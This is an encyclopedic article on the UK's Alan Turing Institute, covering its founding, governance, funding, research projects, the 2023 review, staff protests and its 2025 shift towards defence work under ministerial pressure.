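# The Alan Turing Institute: its role, its troubles and its turn to defence

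## What the institute is, who controls it and what it has done

The Alan Turing Institute is a British research body that the government recognises as the national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). It is a charity with offices in the British Library in London, and it gets most of its money from the state. It is named after Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer. Its researchers develop AI methods and apply them to problems in areas such as sea ice, air traffic and intelligence analysis. It also trains people and advises government. In July 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, demanded that it put defence and national security first. In April 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, announced in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* that the institute had produced valuable work and scientific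 excellence but needed reform.

### Founding and legal form

The idea came from the Council for Science and Technology, a group of experts that advises the prime minister. In June 2013 it wrote to him to argue for a national centre for research on algorithms and the uses of data science. George Osborne, then chancellor, announced the institute in his 2014 budget, with £42m for its first five years. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a state funder that is now part of UKRI, set it up in March 2015 with Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London, which put in £5m each. The institute's remit covered only data science until 2017, when AI was added on a government recommendation, according to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), written by an independent panel that examined the institute for EPSRC in 2023.

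The institute is a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders and pays no dividends. It is also a registered charity, so it has to serve a charitable purpose. Its articles of association define that purpose as educating the public in "the fields of data sciences", chiefly by doing research, sharing knowledge and engaging with people outside the profession. This definition does not mention AI, even though the members updated the articles in 2024.

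The company's directors are also the charity's trustees. *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, an entry in the Charity Commission's public register, defines trustees as the people who control a charity's work, management and administration on behalf of its beneficiaries. At the institute they set the strategy, approve the budget and hire the chief executive. A minister has no power to do any of this, but does have influence over the institute's funding.

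The company's members are EPSRC and the five founding universities. (Eight more universities became partners in 2018, but they are not members of the company.) The members and the institute are parties to a joint venture agreement, signed on 31 March 2015, that for nine years governed much of the institute's decision-making. It drew the trustees into operational decisions and gave each of them a veto, so any founding university could use its seat on the board to block a change that everyone else wanted. EPSRC's panel found that this made decisions slow and difficult, and thought it hard to justify now that the universities had stopped paying core funding.

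The members approved a new agreement and new articles in February 2024. Under the new rules, as described in The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24*, each founding member still has a right to one seat but can only propose a shortlist, from which the board chooses. The board must have at least as many independent trustees, meaning those from outside the membership, as members' nominees. The chair must be independent and has the casting vote in a deadlock. The board can appoint a chair only by a supermajority but can remove one by a simple majority. The members still have to approve certain matters, including any further change to the constitution.

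EPSRC is a member of the institute and its main funder, but its representative, Kedar Pandya, is an adviser to the board, not a trustee. Pandya was also the official responsible for the 2023 review. EPSRC's power over the institute comes more from the conditions it can attach to its grant than from company law.

### Where the money comes from

That grant is the core funding, which pays for rent, IT, the executive, and legal, finance and personnel staff, and supports some of the research. Before 2024 EPSRC had been awarding it one year at a time, sometimes late. The £10m award for the financial year that began in April 2023 came in August. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, which gives the funder's summary of the 2023 review, lists sustained core funding as a key finding. The government then announced £100m for the institute in its March 2024 budget.

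The £100m covers five years, an average of £20m a year. That average equals about 44 per cent of the institute's income from all sources in the year to March 2024, which was about £45m. The payments rise by £1m a year, from £18m in 2024–25 to £22m in 2028–29, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025).

This sum sets a new grant against an old year's income, so it shows scale and not the true share. In the year to March 2024 the core award was £10m, or 22 per cent of income. A year later it was £17.8m out of £49.0m, or 36 per cent. (The review panel put core funding at £15m a year in 2023. The likely explanation is that it counted a separate £5m from EPSRC for work on climate and biodiversity.)

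The rest comes from project grants, research partners and contracts. The figures below are from the latest accounts, in which the institute restated the earlier year's total from £45.0m to £44.2m.

| Source of income | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research councils | £19.6m | £22.7m |
| Strategic and other research partners | £11.4m | £9.5m |
| Trading and investments | £12.9m | £16.6m |
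| Donations | £0.3m | £0.2m |
| Total | £44.2m | £49.0m |

The partners include companies and foundations. The Lloyd's Register Foundation gave £10m at the start for research on data in engineering. The drug company Roche has paid for work on why patients respond differently to the same treatment. The Gates Foundation has promised more than $4m over three years for research on the security of national digital identity systems.

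Most trading income passes through a subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited, which holds the institute's partnership with the defence and security services. The subsidiary's income grew from £10.3m to £14.4m between the two years, and by the second it made up 29 per cent of the total. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows a similar trend over a longer period, with income from government contracts rising from £2.9m in the year to March 2021 to £12.9m in the year to March 2025. Not all of these contracts are for defence, but the growth is hard to explain without defence work. Government grants and contracts together made up about three quarters of income in the latest year.

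The institute spent £58.1m in the year to March 2025, £9.2m more than its income, and covered the gap from reserves. The trustees attributed the gap to starting new projects while they were still reviewing the old ones. Staff costs were 54 per cent of the spending. Another quarter went to partner institutions as grants, so the institute funds research elsewhere as well as doing its own.

### Turing 2.0

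By 2023 the institute had worked on several hundred projects. Its leaders conceded that the work had lacked focus, and in March 2023 they published a new strategy, Turing 2.0, to concentrate it.

The strategy has three goals. The first is to do world-class research and apply it to national and global challenges. The second is to build skills in data science and AI by helping to train people at every career stage. The third is to "drive an informed public conversation", which covers public engagement and advice to policymakers, industry and civil society.

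The strategy set three "grand challenges" for the research goal: defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and transforming healthcare. Defence was therefore already a priority more than two years before Kyle's demand, but it ranked equally with the other two.

By 2025 the institute had turned the themes into narrower "missions". The defence mission is to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water stations, from cyber-attack. One environment mission covers forecasting, and another aims to cut carbon emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure. In health, researchers build "digital twins" of patients' hearts, computer replicas on which doctors could one day test treatments. They have automated the process well enough to run it on data from more than 55,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health research database. The project has not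 yet produced a clinical result, and work to get the models into hospitals is still under way.

### What the research produced

Project Bluebird is an attempt to build an AI system for air traffic control. The institute began it in 2021 with the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control. The researchers built a digital twin of UK airspace, which simulates how aircraft move and allows for uncertainty in their paths. They then trained software agents to direct the simulated traffic. In summer 2023 human controllers and AI agents worked side by side for the first time, on situations drawn from historical data.

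Accounts of Bluebird's progress differ, and the later, more modest one is safer to rely on. EPSRC's panel credited the project with delivering the world's first AI system able to control a section of airspace in live trials. But the 2023 trials used past traffic, and in its 2024–25 report the Alan Turing Institute still described live "shadow" trials as an ambition. In a shadow trial, the system receives real traffic data but its instructions do not reach the aircraft.

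IceNet, which the institute developed with the British Antarctic Survey, forecasts Arctic sea ice up to six months ahead. Conventional forecasts rely on physical models, which use equations to calculate how the ocean and atmosphere behave. IceNet instead uses deep learning to learn from data how the ice tends to change. According to the 2023 review, it is more accurate than conventional methods and needs about 2,000 times less computing. Shipping companies and conservationists can use such forecasts.

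The institute's researchers worked with the Met Office, the national weather service, to build FastNet, a machine-learning model that was about as accurate as the Met Office's own global model for variables such as temperature, humidity and pressure. The institute also supported a University of Cambridge team whose system, Aardvark, replaces every step of a weather forecast with a single AI model. Aardvark runs on a desktop computer, forecasts up to ten days ahead and matches the accuracy of the US weather service's global forecast while using about a tenth of the available data. It is debatable how much credit for Aardvark should go to the institute and how much to Cambridge, as it is for much of the work by people who hold posts at both a university and the institute.

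The effect of the policy work is harder to measure. In 2019 the institute published guidance for the public sector on AI ethics and safety, written with the government's Office for AI and its Government Digital Service. A dozen departments put it into practice. Guidance on how to explain AI-assisted decisions to the people they affect followed in 2020, and it influenced a Google tool for checking whether an algorithm treats groups fairly. In 2022 the institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory opened the AI Standards Hub, which helps companies and regulators find and use technical standards for AI. After a year the hub had 1,500 registered members, a database of more than 350 standards and a forum for over 30 regulators, according to the institute. These figures don't show whether any AI system became safer or fairer as a result.

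Another achievement is the Research Engineering Group, a team of software engineers and data scientists who support research across the institute. Universities find such people hard to keep, because academics advance more by publishing papers than by writing working code. EPSRC's panel thought that no university and few companies could match the support that this group and a sister team offered.

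A government commission from spring 2025 is an example of what the institute's in-house technical staff can do at short notice. A team spent six weeks looking for the smallest language model that could still reason well about a complex real-world task, answering health queries from a person's symptoms and medical history. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), small enough to run on a laptop, and used a technique called budget forcing to stop it from ending its reasoning too early or including irrelevant detail. On that one task it performed about as well as the best large models of the time. It would not have matched them on general tests, but that may not matter to a hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside company.

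### Defence work before 2025

When EPSRC's panel began its work in 2023, the institute's defence and security partners already included the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The domestic security service MI5 had joined them more recently.

In 2022 the institute launched the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a policy research group that has published on open-source intelligence and on disinformation in the war in Ukraine. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, later commissioned the centre to study how AI could support national security decisions. For the study, the first of its kind, researchers ran a tabletop exercise in which senior officials responded to intelligence reports based on AI. The researchers concluded that AI could help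 analysts process data faster and more accurately, but that it could also worsen the bias and uncertainty already present in intelligence work. They asked for more guidance for its users. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to consider the findings carefully.

A second centre, for Defence Artificial Intelligence Research, opened in January 2023 with money from Dstl. Its work is more technical. It published two handbooks with the American non-profit MITRE on red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, and blue teaming, in which others defend it. It has also worked on protecting Android malware detectors from attack. By 2024 the institute's partnership with Singapore's defence research agency was in its fourth year. The partnership paid for nine projects on subjects such as counter-terrorism and disinformation.

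The institute's defence ties extended to the review panel, where two of the seven outside members came from Dstl. The panel praised the security research but saw a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation. Defence was therefore already part of the institute's work when Kyle asked for it to be given higher priority.

### The AI Security Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is easy to confuse with the AI Security Institute, a separate body set up by the government, which has a similar name and a larger role in debates about AI safety. The AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also funds UKRI, so it answers directly to ministers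 and has no university members or charity trustees.

The two institutes also do different work, though neither is a regulator. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon, and studies how to make such models safer. The Alan Turing Institute mostly develops and applies AI for particular users, including forecasters, doctors and intelligence analysts, and its policy work covers the use of AI across the public sector.

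The work of the two bodies overlaps somewhat. Both are concerned with red teaming, and in 2024–25 the Alan Turing Institute became a founding member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, industry and universities that works on security threats from AI. Speed may be part of the reason ministers did not give the testing of frontier models to the existing national institute. Officials in some departments told EPSRC's panel that the institute could not always respond at the pace they needed, though this does not prove that speed influenced ministers in 2023. The panel found no agreed account of how the institute related to the new body, to DSIT or to other organisations in the field. It asked for a clear statement of who does what, which the institute could not write without its funders and the government.

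## Criticism of its direction and the staff letters of 2024

Besides finding confusion over roles, EPSRC's panel doubted whether the institute could account for its money and wanted any further core funding to depend on reforms. Outside critics argued that the institute had missed the most important development in its field. Meanwhile, many staff lost confidence in the managers carrying out the reforms.

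### The 2023 five-year review

Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel, which worked from May to December 2023. The other members, besides the two from Dstl, were Julia Black of the London School of Economics, Alistair Fitt, vice-chancellor of Oxford Brookes University, Jonathan Legh-Smith of the industry body UK Quantum, and Sarah Sharples, chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport. None of them represented a founding university or a company that builds AI models.

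The panel interviewed more than 60 people. Over half were managers, researchers, trustees or advisers at the institute. The others included partners such as Roche, NATS and GCHQ, officials from several departments, a member of the government's frontier AI taskforce, and academics from Britain and abroad. Many of the interviewees therefore had a stake in the institute, which may have influenced the panel's praise for it.

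EPSRC's panel saw "strong evidence" of high-quality research with real effects. It singled out for praise the Turing Way, an online handbook on ethical and reproducible data science with more than 400 contributors, and a laboratory run with the Royal Statistical Society that developed methods to answer the government's questions about Covid-19. Companies and foreign partners liked having a "one-stop shop" for reaching academics at several universities. Interviewees in Britain were less sure than those abroad that the institute could represent the country.

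The panel was concerned about five areas: governance, implementation of the strategy, relationships with the rest of the field, financial management and operational effectiveness. The governance problem was mostly the founding universities' vetoes. The panel liked the Turing 2.0 strategy but could not tell which existing activities the institute would stop, and it doubted that the staff understood the plan as clearly as their leaders did. Some researchers outside the institute felt shut out. The panel struggled to work out how the institute had spent its core grant, and it received no financial projections for the next five years. The operational concern was partly that nobody had settled what the institute should do for government or for business.

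The panel set four conditions for further core funding:

1. a new constitution, by the end of 2024, that would let the institute act in the interests of the whole country;
2. a clearer account of what Turing 2.0 would involve and achieve;
3. a plan for carrying it out, with milestones and a list of the activities to stop, change or start;
4. a financial plan for five years, covering all income and spending.

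The last three were due in March 2024. If the institute met the conditions, the panel wanted EPSRC to fund it for another five years.

UKRI's own auditors examined the institute at the same time. They gave an opinion of "moderate" assurance on its governance, meaning the system was good but needed some improvements. For example, the institute had chosen not to appoint an internal auditor, and the auditors saw a case for having one.

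The auditors gave a worse opinion, "limited" assurance, on the use of UKRI's money. The main problem was that staff had not filled in timesheets consistently. When a researcher splits the week between a UKRI project and other work, the timesheet is the evidence that UKRI is paying only for its share. Without it, the auditors could not rely on what the institute had charged for that researcher's time. The institute also used a flat rate for overheads and buildings because it had no method for calculating the real cost, and it recorded core spending when it paid the money rather than when it incurred the cost.

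EPSRC bears some of the blame for the last two faults, because it had agreed to the flat rate as a stopgap and had issued the guidance behind the cash accounting. The auditors reported that the institute could not prove that some of its charges were right, which is serious for a body funded largely by public money, but they did not report that anyone had misused funds. UKRI decided that, until the institute had fixed the problems, it would carry out extra checks on the institute's final expenditure statements before making the last payment on a grant.

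The panel also advised UKRI not to reuse the model, processes and governance of the institute's founding, here or elsewhere, "without understanding the implications of such a choice". This falls short of a ban, but it is harsh criticism of a structure that the reviewers' own client had helped to create.

Jean Innes, appointed chief executive in July 2023, replied in a foreword to the published review. She wrote that the institute had "significantly updated and streamlined" its constitution and was already dealing with the other conditions. She was right about the constitution, since the members had approved the new articles in February 2024, ten months ahead of the deadline. She took the review as a vote of confidence in Turing 2.0. The Times Higher Education headline *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) suggests that the press saw it differently. *Ten years of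 Turing* (2025), a set of slides by a Cambridge insider looking back on the institute's first decade, called the review "badly ambiguous" and complained that it had come two years late.

### Too many projects, and competition with universities

The most common outside criticism was that the institute did too many small things. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, made this case in a July 2025 report. Ben Johnson (2025), who co-wrote the report, summarised it in a series of social media posts, saying that the institute had received more than £200m from the government since 2015 but had drifted from its mission and spread its research thinly. He made an exception for the defence and security work.

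The critics were right that the institute had too many projects, and its leaders had conceded as much. In early 2025, two years after they launched a strategy to narrow the work, the institute still had 101 initiatives under way, according to Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*, which relays a newspaper report. The institute's total spending that year, including rent and administration, came to less than £600,000 per initiative.

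The blog post *How to reform a National AI Institute?* (2025), written anonymously from an insider's perspective, defends the institute's breadth on the grounds that nobody can predict where useful ideas will come from. The World Wide Web came out of a particle physics laboratory, and the chip designer ARM grew out of the BBC's wish for a cheap computer. The post admits that the institute's work outside defence was of mixed quality, but points out that companies in banking and pharmaceuticals kept coming back, some paying about £1m a year. This is decent evidence that the work was useful to someone. It is weaker as a defence of the institute's breadth, because Britain's universities already run many small and varied projects, and a national institute has to offer something that they can't.

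A better excuse is the way EPSRC paid the core grant. The panel found that awarding it one year at a time had been "detrimental", because the institute could not plan far ahead or start a multi-year programme without significant risk. An organisation in that position will tend to choose small projects. However, the panel was describing only "the last couple of years" before 2023. The institute began with five years of funding and was already collecting projects then.

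The critics' second complaint was that the institute did work that universities could have done, and competed with them for the money to do it. The evidence for this is more mixed. Several academics told EPSRC's panel they worried that the institute was both their collaborator and their rival for grants and contracts. Some people in the field thought a single university could have carried out the institute's research programmes. But the panel also heard the opposite, and it found programmes that ordinary research grants could not easily have supported, such as the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. It recommended that EPSRC and the institute agree on when the institute could enter UKRI's funding competitions.

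### Did it miss large language models?

The most damaging criticism concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In June 2023, two former party leaders, Tony Blair of Labour and William Hague of the Conservatives, wrote in *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI. They pointed out that its latest strategy, Turing 2.0, made little or no mention of language models. The strategy had come out four months after ChatGPT.

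Their explanation was that the field had changed. Neural networks had been out of fashion until about a decade earlier, particularly in Britain. When they turned out to work, progress came from engineering and computing power, and the expertise moved to technology companies. Senior academics at leading universities were therefore often far from the best current work, and a body built around those universities would be too.

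Blair and Hague did not think money was the whole problem, because the open-source model developer EleutherAI and the Montreal research institute Mila had achieved a lot on fairly small budgets. They proposed that the government wind down the Turing's AI work, leave it to concentrate on digital twins, and spend the money on a new national laboratory to test and control advanced AI.

Other critics were blunter. In 2023 Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, called the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) quotes his remark in a longer history of the institute's failings. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, wrote in UnHerd (2025) that the institute had been slow to see the importance of language models and was often distracted by politicised debates about ethics. Like Johnson,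 he had a higher opinion of the defence team, which drew on people from outside academia and worked directly with the security services.

In the institute's defence, AI had been part of its remit only since 2017. It could also never have afforded to build a leading language model. By Blair and Hague's own figures, a single training run at a company like OpenAI cost hundreds of millions of dollars, many times the institute's annual core grant. Blair and Hague also criticise the strategies of the University of Cambridge and the government in the same sentence as the institute's. The insider who wrote the 2025 blog post makes a similar point with some irritation, asking who could have known that one neat paper on neural networks would lead to all this.

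These replies address the claim that the institute should have built such models, but not the claim that it should have seen them coming. Following other people's research costs little, and the government looked to the institute for advice on AI. The institute had time to notice before ChatGPT, since Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Single-year funding can't explain the lapse either, because the transformer appeared while the institute was still funded under its original five-year settlement. Blair and Hague therefore have the stronger argument on foresight, though many others also failed to see the models coming.

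The 2023 review is little help here because its panel did not consider language models. It judged the vision of Turing 2.0 "appropriate" for the next five years, though Blair and Hague had criticised that strategy for omitting language models. A panel with a member from one of the companies building the models might have questioned the omission.

The institute seems to have been capable of working on such models, but late to start. It did later hire and train people who could do this work, as its small health model of 2025 showed. According to the blog post, it also recruited strong researchers and engineers while technology companies were offering starting salaries three or four times as high.

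The critics also disagreed about what to do. Blair and Hague wanted to take AI away from the institute, while the Centre for British Progress wanted to keep the institute and rebuild it. According to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025), the centre called for the whole board to be replaced, with priority for leaders from AI, defence and start-ups, and for a chief executive with defence experience. The business news site BusinessCloud reported that the centre also blamed the way funders and universities shared power, which left it unclear who was accountable. By July 2025 this criticism was partly out of date, because the new constitution had removed the universities' vetoes on the board. But few people defended the original design. Even the Cambridge insider called it "exclusive, and fragmented at same time", and thought the institute should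 have included everyone from the first day and been based outside London.

### The staff letters

The first big staff protest was over the institute's decision in early 2024 to give four senior scientific posts to male academics. Three of the posts matched the grand challenges of Turing 2.0, and the fourth was for fundamental research. More than 180 people signed a letter of protest to Innes, chief operating officer Jonathan Atkins and chief scientist Mark Girolami.

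The signatories said they did not mean to belittle the four men. They asked how the institute encouraged applications from under-represented groups, and how many women had been on the shortlists. The level of leadership they were writing about had 13 men and 6 women, while women made up 47 per cent of the whole workforce, according to Personnel Today's *Alan Turing Institute employees question commitment to diversity*. Innes replied that the institute had made the appointments on merit, through fair and open competition, and that she welcomed a discussion about what more it could do.

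Four appointments are too few to prove bias, and outsiders can't tell whether the process was fair without seeing the shortlists. But EPSRC's panel had already found, in a report finished in December 2023, that the diversity it saw among staff was less evident among senior and programme leaders, and had recommended that the institute address this.

The second letter went much further than the first, though only about half as many people signed it. At the end of 2024, 93 members of staff told the board they had no confidence in the leadership team, according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. BusinessCloud lists their grounds as governance, transparency, diversity, strategic direction and possible redundancies. They also warned that cost cuts were putting the institute's reputation at risk, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns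 at Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

The reviewers had told the managers to concentrate the work and to list what they would stop, and the managers were now preparing to do it. Staff complained that the changes were abrupt and badly explained. Some of the projects at risk covered online safety, health inequality and AI ethics, the kind of work that critics such as Chalmers thought the institute should do less of. The staff and the outside critics had both lost faith in the leadership, but for nearly opposite reasons, so satisfying one group would have angered the other.

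The core grant rose sharply in the year of the second letter, yet the institute was planning to cut jobs. An employee who had seen only the headlines about the government's five-year award could also reasonably have asked where the money was going. The institute was spending well beyond its income and drawing on its reserves, which partly explains the planned cuts.

The job cuts went ahead in 2025. The institute was still considering them in March, but by August it had told about 50 of its more than 400 employees that they were at risk of redundancy, meaning their posts might be cut. In a letter to staff that month, managers said that there would be more redundancies and that some contracts would not be renewed, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*.

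### The complaint to UKRI

Someone also took the staff's concerns to UKRI, the institute's funder, in an anonymous whistleblowing complaint, apparently in December 2024, the date given in a later question in the House of Lords. The question described concerns about the openness of the institute's finances, its duty of care, and protection for staff who spoke up about governance and leadership.

The institute and UKRI later gave seemingly conflicting accounts of how the complaint was handled. The institute said an independent investigation of the complaint had found no concerns. UKRI said it had not investigated the complaint, because the institute is an independent legal entity, and had passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team.

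A government minister, Lord Vallance, largely reconciled the two in September 2025. In a written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces, he confirmed that UKRI had sent the complaint to the institute to investigate and had then received the response to "an independent review of that complaint". So there does seem to have been an independent review, but it took place after the funder had handed the complaint back to the organisation it was about.

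The reliability of the review depends on who carried it out, who chose them and what they could see, but neither the institute's statement nor the minister's answer gives those details. The finding of "no concerns" is also the institute's own summary. These gaps do not show that the complaint was justified, but they make the outcome weaker evidence than an investigation by UKRI would have been.

UKRI's reason for not intervening is legally sound, since the trustees are responsible for how the institute treats its staff. It is less convincing on money, because the institute's legal independence had not stopped UKRI's auditors from reviewing its use of grants about a year earlier and finding fault with it. The Charity Commission was the one obvious authority left for staff who distrusted the institute's own procedures, and some of them complained to it in 2025.

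## Peter Kyle's demand and the move to defence

In July 2025, Peter Kyle, the science secretary and head of DSIT, wrote to Douglas Gurr, the chair of the institute's trustees, asking for a new direction and new leaders. News of the staff's complaint to the Charity Commission broke about a month later.

### What Kyle asked for

Kyle mainly asked the institute to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", as Villegas reported in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (2025). Sovereign capabilities are AI systems and skills that a country can control and use without depending on foreign suppliers. According to UKTN, Kyle wanted defence and security projects to form "a core" of the institute's activities. He also wanted closer ties with the defence, security and intelligence communities.

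"A core" leaves room for other work, but Kyle wanted that work to change too. He wrote that non-defence activity "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus and strengthen Britain's sovereign AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. A British-built weather model could be justified on those terms fairly easily, but research on health inequality would be hard to justify.

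Chalmers, writing in UnHerd, described the letter as an instruction to shut down the vast majority of the institute's research programmes. The passages that other journalists quoted are about redirecting work, not closing programmes on that scale, and the institute had already chosen most of its closures before Kyle wrote.

Kyle also said he wanted research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do, with tangible results for the government's priorities. Outside critics had been asking for something similar, and such research need not involve defence.

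Kyle asked for an executive team with "a relevant background and sector knowledge to lead this transition". Of his requests, this one interfered most with the trustees' role, because they are responsible for hiring the chief executive.

Kyle wrote that the institute should continue to receive the funding it needed to carry out its reforms and deliver Turing 2.0. The government would keep its research funding from defence and security budgets at the current level for three years, place more defence and security staff inside the institute, and supply it with new research problems. But further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, and the government might review the longer-term funding in 2026. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reports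 that employees alleged Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding altogether. The quoted wording is milder, but after two years of large deficits the institute's managers would have understood that its funding was at risk.

The timing fitted the government's wider plans. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had just committed Britain to a Nato target of spending 5 per cent of national income on defence and security by 2035, and a government review had called for the armed forces to use more AI and autonomous systems. Up to 1.5 percentage points of the target can go on security-related investment. When the BBC asked whether the institute's funding would count, Downing Street replied that this part would include investments that make society more resilient, which did not rule it out. There is no evidence that this accounting question motivated Kyle.

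### How a minister can steer a charity

Kyle could not order the trustees to do anything, and he acknowledged in the letter that the institute was independent. His influence came from money. DSIT funded EPSRC through UKRI, and EPSRC was due to pay the institute £19m in core funding in 2025–26. The five-year grant already required a review at its midpoint, so the 2026 funding review Kyle mentioned was already scheduled.

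The state is also one of the institute's biggest customers. In the year to March 2025, the core grant and the subsidiary that handles the defence partnership together brought in about two thirds of its income. The trustees could legally have refused Kyle's request, but they were in a poor position to risk that money. The institute's accounts show £11.1m in free reserves at the end of that year, which would last about seven months based on its own estimate of operating costs.

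The constitutional reforms of 2024 probably made it easier for the board to agree, because they ended the founding universities' vetoes. Those vetoes had slowed reform, but they could also have been used to resist ministers.

Ministers described their role differently depending on the question. In May 2025, before the letter, Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that the institute was an independent charity but that public funding gave government "a clear responsibility" to ensure it was well run. He had met its leaders that week (Hansard, *Science and Innovation*, 2025). In July another minister, Feryal Clark, wrote that Kyle had merely "proposed" a shift, which the institute was handling internally (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

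In September a peer asked about claims that universities were threatening to sue the institute over cancelled partnerships. Parallel Parliament records Vallance's reply that the institute was an independent legal entity and was handling such changes itself. He gave much the same answer about the possible closure of the public policy programme, whose two directors had left. Yet a day earlier he had written that the government was working closely with UKRI and the institute to deliver Kyle's vision, so ministers were helping to set the institute's direction while leaving it responsible for the consequences.

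### The institute's reply

The institute at first responded briefly, welcoming the recognition of its "critical role". The full reply came on 15 August 2025 from Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, who announced her resignation three weeks later. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that they agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and said the institute had a duty to help protect the country "at this time of national need".

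They also said the institute had set up a working group of senior government officials and its own staff, The Stack reported. The group had already picked some areas to start with and would meet regularly. Gurr and Innes promised closer relationships with the defence and security communities "at executive and board level", which went some way towards Kyle's request about leadership without promising to replace anyone.

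They did not accept that defence would be the institute's only subject, and wrote that work on the environment and healthcare would continue where it could support the government's missions and the interests of philanthropic and private funders. That commitment covered projects that a minister or a donor wanted, but not those that only researchers supported.

The managers' private account seems to have been less consistent. At a staff meeting after Innes resigned, Gurr and other leaders reportedly told employees that health and environment work might continue with money from outside government, and later that the institute needed to focus on the government's priorities. They also allegedly said that ministers had no interest in work on digital society and policy. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports these remarks but does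 not name its sources for them.

### The October 2025 programme

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as science secretary in September, but the policy continued. In late October the institute announced a new science and innovation programme. It kept the three themes of Turing 2.0, each with its own missions, as Horton set out in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* (2025).

The new element was the defence mission on critical infrastructure. One of its tools, called Smoke and Mirrors, is meant to catch malicious software aimed at machinery in places such as power grids. It creates a convincing imitation of an industrial control system and runs a suspicious file inside it. The malware behaves as though it had reached a real plant, and the tool reports what it tried to do and its probable purpose. Engineers can use the report to quarantine the file and fix the weakness it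 was exploiting. Researchers are also writing standard tests, based on real attacks, for AI agents that would help people defend such systems.

The two environment missions and the health mission were mostly continuations of existing projects. The institute now presented weather, ocean and sea ice forecasting as a way to build "sovereign capability", which shows how non-defence work could be reoriented without changing much of the science. Work on digital hearts also continued, and researchers had by then built more than 3,800 of them to study how age, sex and obesity alter the heart's electrical properties.

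The institute also kept a mission in fundamental research, on faster ways to simulate physical systems. Defence therefore had one of the five missions, but this understates its weight, because the institute also had three research centres for defence and security and planned to deepen its partnerships with those communities. Its latest annual report even discusses Project Bluebird, the air traffic control system, under defence and national security.

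Digital society and policy lost the most in the reorganisation. The institute did not give it a mission and instead made it a "function" that would answer requests from government and others as they arose. Vallance told the Lords in September 2025 that many of the people who had led the institute's work on the wider social questions about AI were moving to academic posts and would continue it there (Hansard, 2025). The research may therefore survive, but it would no longer be done at the national institute.

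### The 78 projects

The October announcement also disclosed that the institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit its strategy. This was about three quarters of the total. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had put the whole portfolio at 104 projects, of which only 22 would go forward. (That leaves 82, not 78, so the institute either spared a few or counted differently later.)

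The institute gave only a combined figure for projects that were completed, spun out to continue elsewhere, or closed, so it is unclear how many fell into each group. The best clue is from the Lords in May 2025, when Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the institute was shutting down at least 21 projects. If all of those are among the 78, closures made up more than a quarter of the total.

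The dates do not support the claim, made in several news reports, that the cuts resulted from Kyle's letter. Claridge, in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025), wrote that the institute had made them to reflect Kyle's vision and secure its funding. But Girolami gave his figures three months before the letter, and in the annual report Innes dated the decisions to the year to March 2025. She attributed them to the board's strategy and to EPSRC's conditions after the 2023 review, and wrote that they did not reflect on the quality of the work. Kyle's letter affected what the institute would do next, and perhaps made it harder to reverse any of the closures.

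A spokesperson told The Stack that the institute would reinvest in its new priority areas as it closed projects. The accounts suggest this would take time, because many projects had brought in their own grants and the trustees expected the loss of that income to cancel out the savings in the short term.

### Crawford's advice

The board commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force, to recommend how the institute could best support the government's AI ambitions in defence, national security and intelligence, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025). Crawford had recently commanded the Air and Space Warfare Centre. His recommendations were due in November 2025.

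Crawford's recommendations do not appear to be public, and neither does any account of which ones the board adopted. Gurr's foreword to the annual report, signed on 9 December, does not mention them. The institute had announced its infrastructure mission before Crawford was due to report, so that decision did not depend on his findings.

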